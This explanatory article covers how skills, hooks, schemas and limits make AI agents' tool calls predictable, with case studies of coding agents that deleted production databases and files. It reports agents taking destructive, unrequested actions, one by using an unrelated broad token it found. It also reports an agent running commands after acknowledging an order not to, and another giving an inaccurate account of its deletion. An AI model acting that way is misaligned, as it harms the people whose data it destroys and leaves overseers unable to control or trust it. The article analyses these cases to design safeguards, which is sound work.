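# How skills and guardrails make AI agents use tools predictably

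## How an agent calls tools, and what can be fixed in advance

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result, and choosing again until the task is over. Its actions are calls to tools, such as a shell command, a database or an airline's booking system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. An agent can make different calls on different runs, even when the request is the same. In a chatbot, this variation usually changes only the phrasing, but in an agent it can affect whether a customer gets a refund, and some calls, such as deleting a database, are hard to undo.

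Developers reduce the variation in an agent's tool calls by writing instructions and code in advance. The instructions include standing ones that apply to a whole project and skills, which are procedures for one kind of task. The code checks a call before it takes effect or replaces a series of calls with a fixed script. How much each of these can fix in advance depends on where it acts in the agent's loop.

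### A single call, step by step

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, traces a tool call through a small example. A user asks what the weather is in San Francisco. The harness, the software around the model that supplies its context and carries out its calls, sends the model this question and a description of one tool. The description contains the tool's name (get_weather), a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which formally defines the arguments it takes. The only argument here is a piece of text called "location".

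The model cannot look anything up. It can only produce text, and in this case the text is a structured request, which in essence looks like this:

```
{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}}
```

The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and gets back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". It then sends the model the whole conversation again with this result at the end. Each tool request carries an identifier that lets the harness match results to calls, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The model then chooses again, and because it has the information it needs, it answers the user in prose and the loop stops. If the lookup had failed, the model might have issued a second call, and the harness would have repeated the process.

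"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It sees a tool's schema and result, but not the code behind it. When the model requests a call, ordinary software can inspect, alter or refuse it before it runs. Most of the safeguards that developers have built act at this point. But Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the developer normally sees those calls only after they have run.

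### Four things that "deterministic" can mean

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent is about to settle on its next action. It may look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask a clarifying question or deny the request, and the scores for these are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option i is

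p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of that option and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer can often choose. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. An agent that samples from them will do something other than look up the order in more than a third of its runs. At a temperature of 0.5 the lookup rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 45%, with the same scores throughout.

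Each chosen token joins the context for the tokens after it, and the result of each finished call joins the context for the next call, so small differences can grow. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on another. The two queries are nearly the same as text, but they return different customers.

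A deterministic process always gives the same result for the same input. Someone who asks for a deterministic agent may want the model's wording to be identical on every run. They may want every call to have a valid form, with a real tool name and arguments of the right type. They may want a fixed order of calls, so that the agent always checks whether a customer is eligible before it issues a refund. Or they may care about the effect on the world, such as whether the customer receives the right amount exactly once.

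One of these can change while another stays the same. Two runs can differ in every sentence of their reasoning and still issue the same calls in the same order. The same call can also have different effects, because a command to delete all orders older than thirty days removes different rows on Tuesday than on Monday. Hydari and Iqbal point out that no random seed can keep a database row unchanged or prevent a timeout. The business that runs the agent presumably cares most about the effect, which is also the hardest of the four to hold constant from inside the model.

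### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's wording can vary even at temperature zero, where the decoder always takes the token with the highest score, which should in theory remove chance. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The lab asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

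The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, 0.1 + 10^20 − 10^20 gives 0 if the computer adds from left to right, and 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't control. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one scores higher. The lab rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts then matched.

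The repair slows the server down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the lab's server took 42 seconds to do work that had taken 26, though the lab had done little optimisation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a single request for deterministic output forced every other request in its batch through the slower routines and throughput fell by 56%. That may be why, as the same paper suggests, operators largely keep the technique for debugging. Factors other than batch size also make outputs diverge, and Yuan et al. (2025) studied the effects of hardware, software and numerical precision in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

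*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities and found it significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those close to 0 or 1. If the same holds for tool calls, an instruction that makes one next call much more probable than any other protects against this noise as well as against ordinary sampling. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since a model that picks the wrong table at temperature zero on a reproducible server will pick it every time.

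### What a strict schema guarantees

The form of a call is much easier to fix. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the usual method, constrained decoding. The software translates the tool's schema into a grammar. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, training alone brought a model's score to 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100%.

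Anthropic's *Strict tool use* offers the same guarantee and illustrates it with a booking system that expects the number of passengers as an integer. The constraint makes the model send the number 2, where it might otherwise send the word "two" or the digit 2 as text and cause the booking code to fail. OpenAI's current documentation lists two exceptions to the guarantee: the model may refuse the request for safety reasons, or it may reach its length limit before finishing.

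The schema cannot check whether there really are two passengers. A search for flights on 1 June satisfies it even if the customer asked for 1 July, and OpenAI warned in its announcement that a model can still make mistakes in the values. A developer can rule out some of these mistakes by narrowing the schema. The query tool in OpenAI's example accepts one table name, "orders", and seven named columns, so the model cannot request a different table through it. Even a narrow schema catches only errors that show up as a wrong type or a value that isn't on the allowed list. A schema for a refund tool cannot record that the agent should have looked up the order first, or should not have called the tool at all.

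### Small error rates over many steps

The remaining mistakes can ruin a long task even if they are rare at each step. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Raising each step to 99% raises the success rate for the whole task to 82%. To finish 95% of such tasks, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

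Assuming that steps fail independently is convenient but often inaccurate. An agent that looks up the wrong customer at the second step will probably get the next ten steps wrong too. But an agent that sees an error message can often correct itself, in which case the failed step does little harm. The 36% figure therefore illustrates how errors multiply and is not a forecast.

A similar question arises when an agent does the same task again and again. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents in retail and air travel, introduced a measure called pass^k for this purpose: the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming problems, where a test can pick out the one good attempt, but a customer whose refund went wrong gets no benefit from the run in which it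 would have gone right. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Take an agent that succeeds in six runs out of eight. For k = 2, its pass@k is 27/28, or 96%, and its pass^k is 15/28, or 54%.

On the retail tasks of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all of eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If the attempts were independent and every task had the same 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time. The tasks probably differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and 48% of the time on the rest would produce both observed rates.

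An agent that is reliable on a quarter of its tasks needs a different fix from one that is slightly unreliable on all of them, but an average doesn't show a developer which kind they have. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this criticism of pass^k itself and instead compares repeated runs task by task, which also shows which tasks a change has made worse.

### Instructions that the model reads

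A tool determines what an agent can do, while a skill describes how and when to do it. For example, a database tool lets the agent run queries, and a skill describes which query to run, what to check first, and when not to query the database. A skill may even prescribe one exact command.

Standing instructions are kept in a text file that the harness loads at the start of every session, whatever the task. Many coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. *Cross-Platform Agent Portability* (Vaughan, 2026) compares AGENTS.md to a company's policies and procedures, and describes CLAUDE.md as a layer of preferences for one agent on top of them. Such a file takes up part of the model's context in every session, so it is better suited to short rules that always apply than to long procedures for occasional jobs.

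Instructions written in advance usually go in a skill, a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with the instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. At the start of a session, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. If the user asks for something that involves a PDF, the agent opens SKILL.md, and if the task is to fill in a form, it also opens forms.md, which covers only forms. Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. *How to add skills support to your agent*, the guide that accompanies the Agent Skills format, estimates that a name and description take up 50 to 100 tokens and recommends keeping the full instructions under 5,000. Twenty skills would therefore take up at most about 2,000 tokens until the agent opens one, compared with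 as much as 100,000 if the harness loaded them all in full.

However, a skill does nothing until the agent opens it. According to the same guide, most products let the model decide when to do so instead of matching keywords in code, so opening a skill is another sampled choice. A vague description makes that choice less reliable, and so can a crowded list. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, limits the list of skills to roughly 2% of the model's context, shortens descriptions to fit, and may leave some skills out. A user can avoid the problem by naming the skill. In a long session, the harness may also drop an open skill's instructions when it summarises old messages to save space. The Agent Skills guide recommends protecting those instructions, because the agent carries on without them and shows no error.

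A model that has read an instruction may still not follow it. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* describes prompts, skills and CLAUDE.md as "usually followed, never guaranteed". For this reason, a skill can also contain scripts. Anthropic's PDF skill includes a short Python program that lists all the fields in a form and returns the same list every time for a given file. The model still decides whether to run the script, but the script fixes the order of operations. OpenAI advises skill authors to prefer written instructions unless they need deterministic behaviour or outside software, which seems sensible, since a script can handle only the cases its author foresaw.

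Anthropic introduced the skills format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025) noted the next day that GitHub, Cursor and VS Code had signed up but OpenAI had not, and added an update on 20 December, when skills appeared in OpenAI's Codex documentation. By May 2026, Vaughan's *The Agent Skills Open Standard* (2026) counted more than thirty products that read the same files, and by August MemoryPlugin's *Agent skills, explained* (2026) put the number nearer fifty. These products are less compatible than the counts suggest. mcp.directory's *Cross-Agent Skills* found that some need an adapter and others silently rewrite the block at the top of the file, which holds the name and description.

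### Checks that the harness runs

A hook is the developer's own code that the harness runs at a fixed moment. Claude Code offers a series of such moments, and the important one here, PreToolUse, comes just before a tool call executes. A hook that runs then can block the call and send the agent a message about what to do instead. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* also suggests using hooks to keep a log, change a file path or hold the call until a person approves it.

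Unlike a skill, a hook runs whether or not the model decides to use it. A sentence in CLAUDE.md that forbids a destructive command works only if the model follows it. A hook that looks for the same command runs on every shell call, and Crosley notes that it still blocks the command when the user has switched off the normal permission prompts. Anthropic also lets a hook send decisions that require judgment to a Claude model. The check still always runs, but its answer may vary like any other model output. A hook made of plain code gives the same answer for the same call and the same recorded facts, but it lets through any harmful command that its rules don't cover.

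## Agents that deleted databases and files

In 2026, several developers reported that a coding agent had deleted a live database or thousands of files during an ordinary job. The public accounts of three incidents are detailed enough to trace the agent's steps from its task to the call that did the damage. PocketOS, a small software company, lost its production database in April. The owner of a personal website lost another in July, and a Windows user lost 48,218 files in September. Production is the live system that customers use. Developers also keep staging or test copies, where a mistake is supposed to do no harm.

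PocketOS and its hosting company both published accounts of the incident, and these agree on the main facts. The other two stories each rest on a single Reddit post.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April, an AI agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, it came across a credential that didn't match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage in which the hosting company, Railway, keeps a database's contents.

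To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that serves programs as a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The core of the request was one line:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
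```

Railway's software immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database and the volume's own backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The agent was under at least two written rules. One, in Cursor's system prompt, was never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Another, written in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. Crane concludes that both Cursor's safeguards and the project's own rules failed. However, git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. The first rule covers this case only if the model extends it to other irreversible commands. Most people would do that without noticing, but a developer who relies on such a rule is relying on the model to do it too.

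The call made sense only if the volume belonged to staging alone. The agent did not check this before sending the request.

Crane and Railway disagree about why the token had so much power. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively an administrator's password. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that this one covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS says it did not know that a token for managing domains could delete a volume.

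The API also lacked the 48-hour undo window that Railway's dashboard gave users who deleted a volume, so deletions through the API were final. A Railway employee explained this difference in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Agents are much more likely to use the API than the dashboard, so they would normally not have this protection.

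Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. The deletion had happened on a Friday, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Leib's ABC report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), also says that both parties confirmed the recovery. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API.

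Smith (2026) gives a different account in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writing that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud, AWS, then searched for the backups and deleted them too. The article is built around an interview with the head of a company that sells credential management. Crane and Railway, who were directly involved, both describe a Railway token, and Crane describes a single call. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also records a broadly scoped API token used through Railway. The difference matters because going after the backups would have been a second destructive choice by the agent. In the first-hand accounts, the agent made only one, and the backups were lost because of where Railway had stored them.

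### A production database used as a disposable one

The July incident involved a feature of Prisma, a tool that developers use to manage the structure of a database. Prisma stores each change to the structure in a file called a migration, and replaying all the migrations in order on an empty database recreates the current structure. To compare the migrations with the structure a developer wants, older versions of Prisma replay them in a shadow database, a second database that exists only for this purpose. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that the tool usually creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Some hosting services forbid that, so the developer has to supply the address of a spare database. Prisma resets the database at that address, so the documentation warns developers not to use the address of their real one.

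According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer's agent deleted a database on 28 July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), gives the most detail. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent had permission to explore the code, run commands, and fix problems in the database's structure and content without asking. Antipov mentions no rule against destructive commands.

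The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and passed the production database's address to `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared because the old migrations had never included them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

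The call was safe only if the address led to a database that nobody needed. According to Antipov, the agent mistook production for a test environment. But the agent may have known which database it was using and misunderstood what the option does, since a command called "diff" sounds as if it only compares things. Both mistakes produce the same command, so the command can't show which one occurred.

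In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, forum user azarapersi describes running the same command with the same error and losing every table in a production database. The user presents this as their own mistake and doesn't blame an agent. The case supports the argument of Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog, that such losses are failures of tools more than of agents. Madden notes that the shadow database is wiped at the start of every run with no prompt, so one address in the wrong field is enough to erase a production database. Madden is also promoting Prisma 8, which has no shadow database and plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the structure without connecting to any database.

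The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July case, but two of them are later write-ups of the developer's Reddit post, so the developer is the only source for the order of events. According to Prisma's documentation, though, the reported command would have emptied the database.

### The files behind a folder link

A junction in Windows looks like a folder but links to another folder elsewhere on the computer. A developer might use one to give a test copy of a program access to a large set of data without duplicating the data. A program that deletes a folder usually removes each file and enters each subfolder in turn. When it reaches a junction, it should remove only the link. If it treats the junction as an ordinary subfolder, it follows the link and deletes the original files.

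A Claude Code user lost 48,218 files in September when a deletion followed Windows junctions into live files, according to a Reddit post that the user later deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* says the agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. It had successfully finished most of the work and was rebuilding a test environment when the deletion happened. A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself and that the script failed to recognise the junctions.

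The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which is about 470 files a second. The script was presumably deterministic, which made things worse here because it repeated one wrong step thousands of times and gave the model no chance to notice the mistake. A check on the tool call might not have helped, because the call was a request to run a script, and the check would have had to read that script and work out where each folder led.

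The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository and left the file history it held unrecoverable. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"), notes that the agent deleted data that could have helped reverse the changes. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup. SC Media UK does not mention any recovery of the files or any instruction that the agent disobeyed.

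Other users have reported similar losses with agents from two companies, though these are also individual reports. A user wrote in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI's Codex wiped about 240 GB, including a downloads folder the user had moved from one drive to another. In August, Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* that an agent had mistaken a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

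### What the agents wrote afterwards

All three agents produced text admitting fault, and the press gave these admissions a lot of attention. The headline *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) comes from the Windows case. The PocketOS agent's admission is the most elaborate. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

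A language model answers a question about its own past as it answers any other, by writing a likely continuation of the conversation. This conversation contained the rules, the request to Railway and an unhappy user, so a list of broken rules was a likely continuation. The model might have written the same list whatever had led to the request. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* notes that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that some details of the story come from the chatbot itself.

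Parts of such a text can still be useful because someone can check them. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's documentation and the project's files, and found them consistent. The request to Railway is on record. The statement that the agent "guessed" has no such support, so designing a safeguard around it would be a mistake.

Even an agent's statements about the damage need checking. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a user's database. The user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, which turned out to be wrong. In the Prisma case, by contrast, the agent interrupted its routine progress reports to say it had to stop and look for damage, then correctly told the developer that the database was gone.

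### Mistakes the cases have in common

In each of the three cases, the agent could have looked up the fact it got wrong. One could have checked in Railway which environment used the volume, another could have compared the address it gave Prisma with the address of the live site, and the third could have listed the folders that were really links. These checks are read-only and take seconds. Agents also skip them in routine work, where the result is usually just a wrong answer.

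An agent can easily mistake one environment for another because it often sees little that distinguishes them. It sees a volume as a string of letters and digits, and a database as an address in a settings file. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that never looked for production credentials. A settings file in its working folder contained the production address, and the agent's Prisma command picked it up automatically. Without that file, the same command would have run against a local database and done no damage. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, searched for a token, but both agents could reach production only because somebody had left a credential where they were working.

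Tools can also lead an agent towards the destructive option. Madden quotes error messages that appear when a risky command is blocked and include, in the same sentence, the flag that overrides the block. An agent trying to make a command succeed will often add the flag. Madden traces one loss of 87 tables to this pattern. The request concerned a single field, and the settings file pointed at production.

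Written prohibitions failed in more than one way. The PocketOS rule about git commands did not quite cover what the agent did. Crane also describes a December 2025 incident in which a user told Cursor not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the software meant to enforce the restriction, so the model may not have been the only cause.

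An instruction can also disappear from an agent's context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, a personal agent, had deleted emails from her inbox. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, includes the episode in a collection of cautionary tales. The usual explanation is that Yue had told the agent to ask before acting, but this instruction dropped out of its context as the session grew. This is plausible because a harness can lose instructions when it summarises a long session, though the deletion is better attested than the explanation. If this explanation is right, a more obedient model would not have helped, because the model was no longer receiving the instruction.

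None of these stories shows how often agents destroy data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells software that protects companies' data from such agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. More importantly, calculating a rate would require knowing how many times agents ran with similar access and deleted nothing they shouldn't have. Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, while a developer who restores a backup may never tell anyone.

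### Limits outside the agent

Crane's post ends with demands to the industry, including that a system prompt should never be the only layer of safety. The table shows how four limits outside the model relate to each case.

| Limit | PocketOS | Prisma | Windows junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A token that could only change domains would have blocked the call | Read-only access would have blocked the reset, but also the repairs the developer wanted | An account that could write only to the test folder would have protected the live files |
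| Separate environments | Staging existed, but the token also reached production | A test database would have taken the damage | A test environment existed, but junctions led out of it |
| Confirmation or delay by the service | The 48-hour delay covered the dashboard and not the API | Prisma emptied the shadow database without asking | The script deleted files with no pause for approval |
| Backups kept apart | Railway held copies off site | Backups covered part of the data | The project had no remote backup |

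The first row applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. This is difficult on Railway because its narrower tokens mainly restrict where a token works, such as one project or one environment. If PocketOS used its token for the domains of its live service, even a token restricted to production might have been able to delete the production volume. Crane therefore asks for tokens that developers can also restrict by operation. Smith's interviewee, who sells a product for this, adds that people who build agents tend to grant broad access at the start so that the agent won't stall later for lack of a permission.

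Separate environments avoid part of this difficulty, because an agent can have broad powers over a copy. The Prisma developer wanted an agent that could repair the database's structure, which a read-only account can't do. The agent could have made the same mistake on a test database without affecting anyone's reviews. But PocketOS and the Windows user already had a separate environment, and in both cases something connected it to the live one. To find such connections, a developer has to search the agent's working folders for credentials and links, and repeat the search whenever the folders change.

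Requiring confirmation works only if the agent can't give it itself. Crane proposes having a person type the name of the volume or approve the deletion by text message or email. When Prisma 6.15 or later detects an agent, it blocks its most destructive commands until a human consents. Prisma 8 still has a flag that accepts destructive changes, but it covers only the deletions listed in the current plan, whereas the old flag accepted anything the command destroyed. A developer can add a similar check with a hook that blocks destructive commands, though a hook that searched for words such as "drop" or "reset" would have let `prisma migrate diff` through.

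Railway left confirmation out of its API because companies use the API in automated scripts that run with nobody present, and a script that waits for approval will hang. The 48-hour delay avoids this problem, because the script gets a response immediately and a person can still reverse the deletion. The delay only helps if somebody notices the deletion within those two days. Crane noticed at once, but a company that loses a rarely used archive might not.

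Backups largely determine how much damage a deletion does, but they help only if the call or credential that deletes the original can't also delete the copy. Railway's ordinary backups and the Windows user's Git history lacked this protection, and Madden cites another agent that deleted a database server together with its snapshots. A copy on a different service, under a password the agent never sees, would have survived all three deletions.

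Railway now recommends that agents connect through a dedicated server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That could be true only if the agent has no other way to connect. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing protections by finding an old token and calling the API directly, and an agent that can run shell commands could do the same again. Madden more cautiously writes that no tool can stop a process that holds the production keys from opening its own connection. Prisma plans a service that runs migrations remotely, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs those keys.

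A simpler measure is to specify in advance which commands can run. Wisp's automated pipeline could run only `prisma migrate deploy` and `prisma migrate status` on its production database, so the investigators could rule out the pipeline as the cause of the data loss. The agent session that wiped the database had no such restriction.

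## A database migration skill that fixes the exact command

A developer who can't limit an agent to a short list of commands can still write down the one command it should use for a risky job. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* illustrates this with a database migration, which changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. The agent is to run one script with two flags:

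```
python scripts/migrate.py --verify --backup
```

The example then adds, "Do not modify the command or add additional flags." Anthropic doesn't explain the flags, but their names suggest that the script makes a backup and checks the result. An agent that wrote its own command each time might skip the backup on a few runs, and nobody would notice until one of those migrations went wrong.

### A complete skill

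Anthropic's example is only those few lines. The invented skill below puts the same command in a full SKILL.md file, along with other parts that Anthropic's guides recommend.

```
---
name: applying-migrations
description: Applies pending migrations to the team's database. Use when
  the user asks to run, apply or deploy a migration. Do NOT use for writing
  a new migration or for resetting a database.
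---

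## Before you start
1. If the user has not named an environment, ask which one to migrate.
2. Run `python scripts/show_target.py`. It prints the environment that the
   current settings point to.
3. If the two differ, stop and tell the user.

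## Apply the migrations
Run this command as it stands:

    python scripts/migrate.py --verify --backup

Do not change it or add flags.

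## Check the result
Run `python scripts/compare_schema.py`. Report success only if it prints OK.

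## If a step fails
Stop. Show the user the full error message and the location of the backup.
Do not retry, restore the backup or try another command unless asked.

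## Never
- Never edit the files in scripts/.
- Never drop, truncate or reset anything to make a migration succeed.
- Never use a credential or address from outside this project's settings.
```

The lines between the dashes are the frontmatter, which the harness reads as data. The name can be up to 64 characters long and may contain only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. Anthropic discourages vague names such as "helper". The description can be up to 1,024 characters long. It has to state what the skill does and when to use it, because the agent may be choosing among more than a hundred skills.

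The last sentence of the description is a negative trigger, which Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude* recommends for skills that open too often. Without it, a request to write a new migration could open a skill that applies one. According to Anthropic, if the frontmatter has a syntax error, Claude Code loads the skill without its description, so the skill still works when a user types its name, but the agent has nothing to match a request against. An author who tests the skill only by typing its name won't notice the error.

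In the PocketOS and Prisma losses, an agent acted on production without checking what it was connected to. The steps before the command are meant to prevent this mistake by having the agent check a specific fact. A script prints the name of the environment, and the agent compares it with the name the user gave. Anthropic's guide similarly gives "Make sure to validate things properly" as an example of a bad instruction and replaces it with a list of conditions, such as that the start date is not in the past.

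The agent checks the database after running the command because a script can finish without an error and still leave the database in the wrong state. The section on failure keeps the agent from improvising. If the backup failed because the disk was full, for example, the agent could otherwise drop the `--backup` flag and try again. Anthropic suggests including instructions for undoing a failed workflow, but this skill lets a person decide whether to restore the backup, because restoring it also erases anything customers have entered since the script made it.

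The prohibitions rule out actions that the steps alone would allow. For example, an agent could edit `migrate.py` and then run the exact command, which would follow the instruction but change what the command does.

Two optional fields in Claude Code protect less than they appear to. Setting `disable-model-invocation` to true lets only a user start the skill, which Anthropic recommends for actions with side effects, such as deployment. But it also removes the skill's description from the agent's context, so if a user asks for a migration in ordinary words, the agent may write its own command. The other field, `allowed-tools`, lists tools that the agent can use without asking for permission while the skill is active, but it doesn't remove any others. A separate field, `disallowed-tools`, removes tools, but only until the user's next message.

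### How much freedom to leave

Anthropic distinguishes three degrees of freedom in a skill. A high-freedom skill gives directions in prose. In Anthropic's example, a code review, the agent analyses the structure, looks for bugs and suggests improvements in whatever way suits the code. A medium-freedom skill supplies a template or a script with parameters, such as a function that generates a report and lets the agent choose the format and whether to include charts. A low-freedom skill prescribes an exact script with few or no parameters, as the database migration skill does.

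How much freedom a skill gives an agent should depend on how fragile and how variable the task is. Anthropic compares the agent to a robot. On a narrow bridge with cliffs on both sides, there is only one safe way forward, so the robot needs exact instructions. In an open field, many routes work, so a general direction is enough. A fixed script for code review would miss problems its author didn't foresee, while general instructions for a database migration would leave the agent to decide each time whether to make a backup.

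The migration example could take Anthropic's recommendation further. If every migration needs a backup and a check, the script can do both by default and take no flags, so an agent can't skip either step by leaving out a flag. The developer would still need a way to skip the backup in an emergency, but could keep that option in a separate script outside the skill.

One skill can also combine different degrees of freedom. The migration skill fixes the command but lets the agent choose how to word its question about the environment and how to explain an error. The right amount of detail also depends on the model. Anthropic advises authors to test a skill on every model they plan to use, since instructions that suit its Opus models may not be detailed enough for the smaller Haiku.

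### Why a bundled script is more consistent

Anthropic prefers a bundled migration script, even though a current model could probably write a good one, because a bundled script is more reliable than generated code, saves tokens and time, and behaves the same way each time.

The bundled script makes the model's behavior more consistent by leaving it few choices. Without the bundled script, the model has to write its own, and a hundred lines takes about a thousand tokens, each of them sampled. It may wrap the changes in a transaction on one run, so that the database undoes all of them if one fails, but not on another. With the bundled script, the model only has to copy a short command already in its context, and each token of the copy should have a probability close to 1. The harness can run the script without showing the model its source, so only the output takes up context.

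A developer can also review and test a bundled script before anyone relies on it, whereas code that an agent writes during a migration may first run on the real database.

But a script repeats its author's mistakes just as consistently, so its error handling matters. Anthropic tells authors to handle errors in the script rather than leave them to the model. Its example is a function that reads a file and, if the file is missing, creates an empty one and carries on. That may be fine for a document tool, but it would be dangerous in a migration script, where a missing settings file is a good reason to stop. The Agent Skills documentation has advice that suits a migration better, recommending that scripts reject ambiguous input with a clear error, return different exit codes for different failures, and offer a dry run that previews a destructive change. Scripts should also be safe to run twice,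 because agents may retry commands.

Microsoft's agent framework gives the agent a tool called `run_skill_script` for running bundled scripts. If a developer offered that tool and no shell, the agent could choose which script to run but couldn't substitute its own command.

### Validation loops

For work an agent can revise, Anthropic recommends a loop where the agent runs a validator, fixes the errors it reports and runs it again. In one example, the agent edits the XML inside a Word document, runs `validate.py` immediately, and rebuilds the document only when validation passes. A useful validator gives specific errors. Anthropic's sample message reports that the field "signature_date" doesn't exist and lists the fields that do, so the agent can correct the name without guessing.

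The loop is safe there because the agent works on an unpacked copy of the document. The invented skill stops at the first failure because, when the check after a migration fails, the database has already changed, and each attempted repair changes it again.

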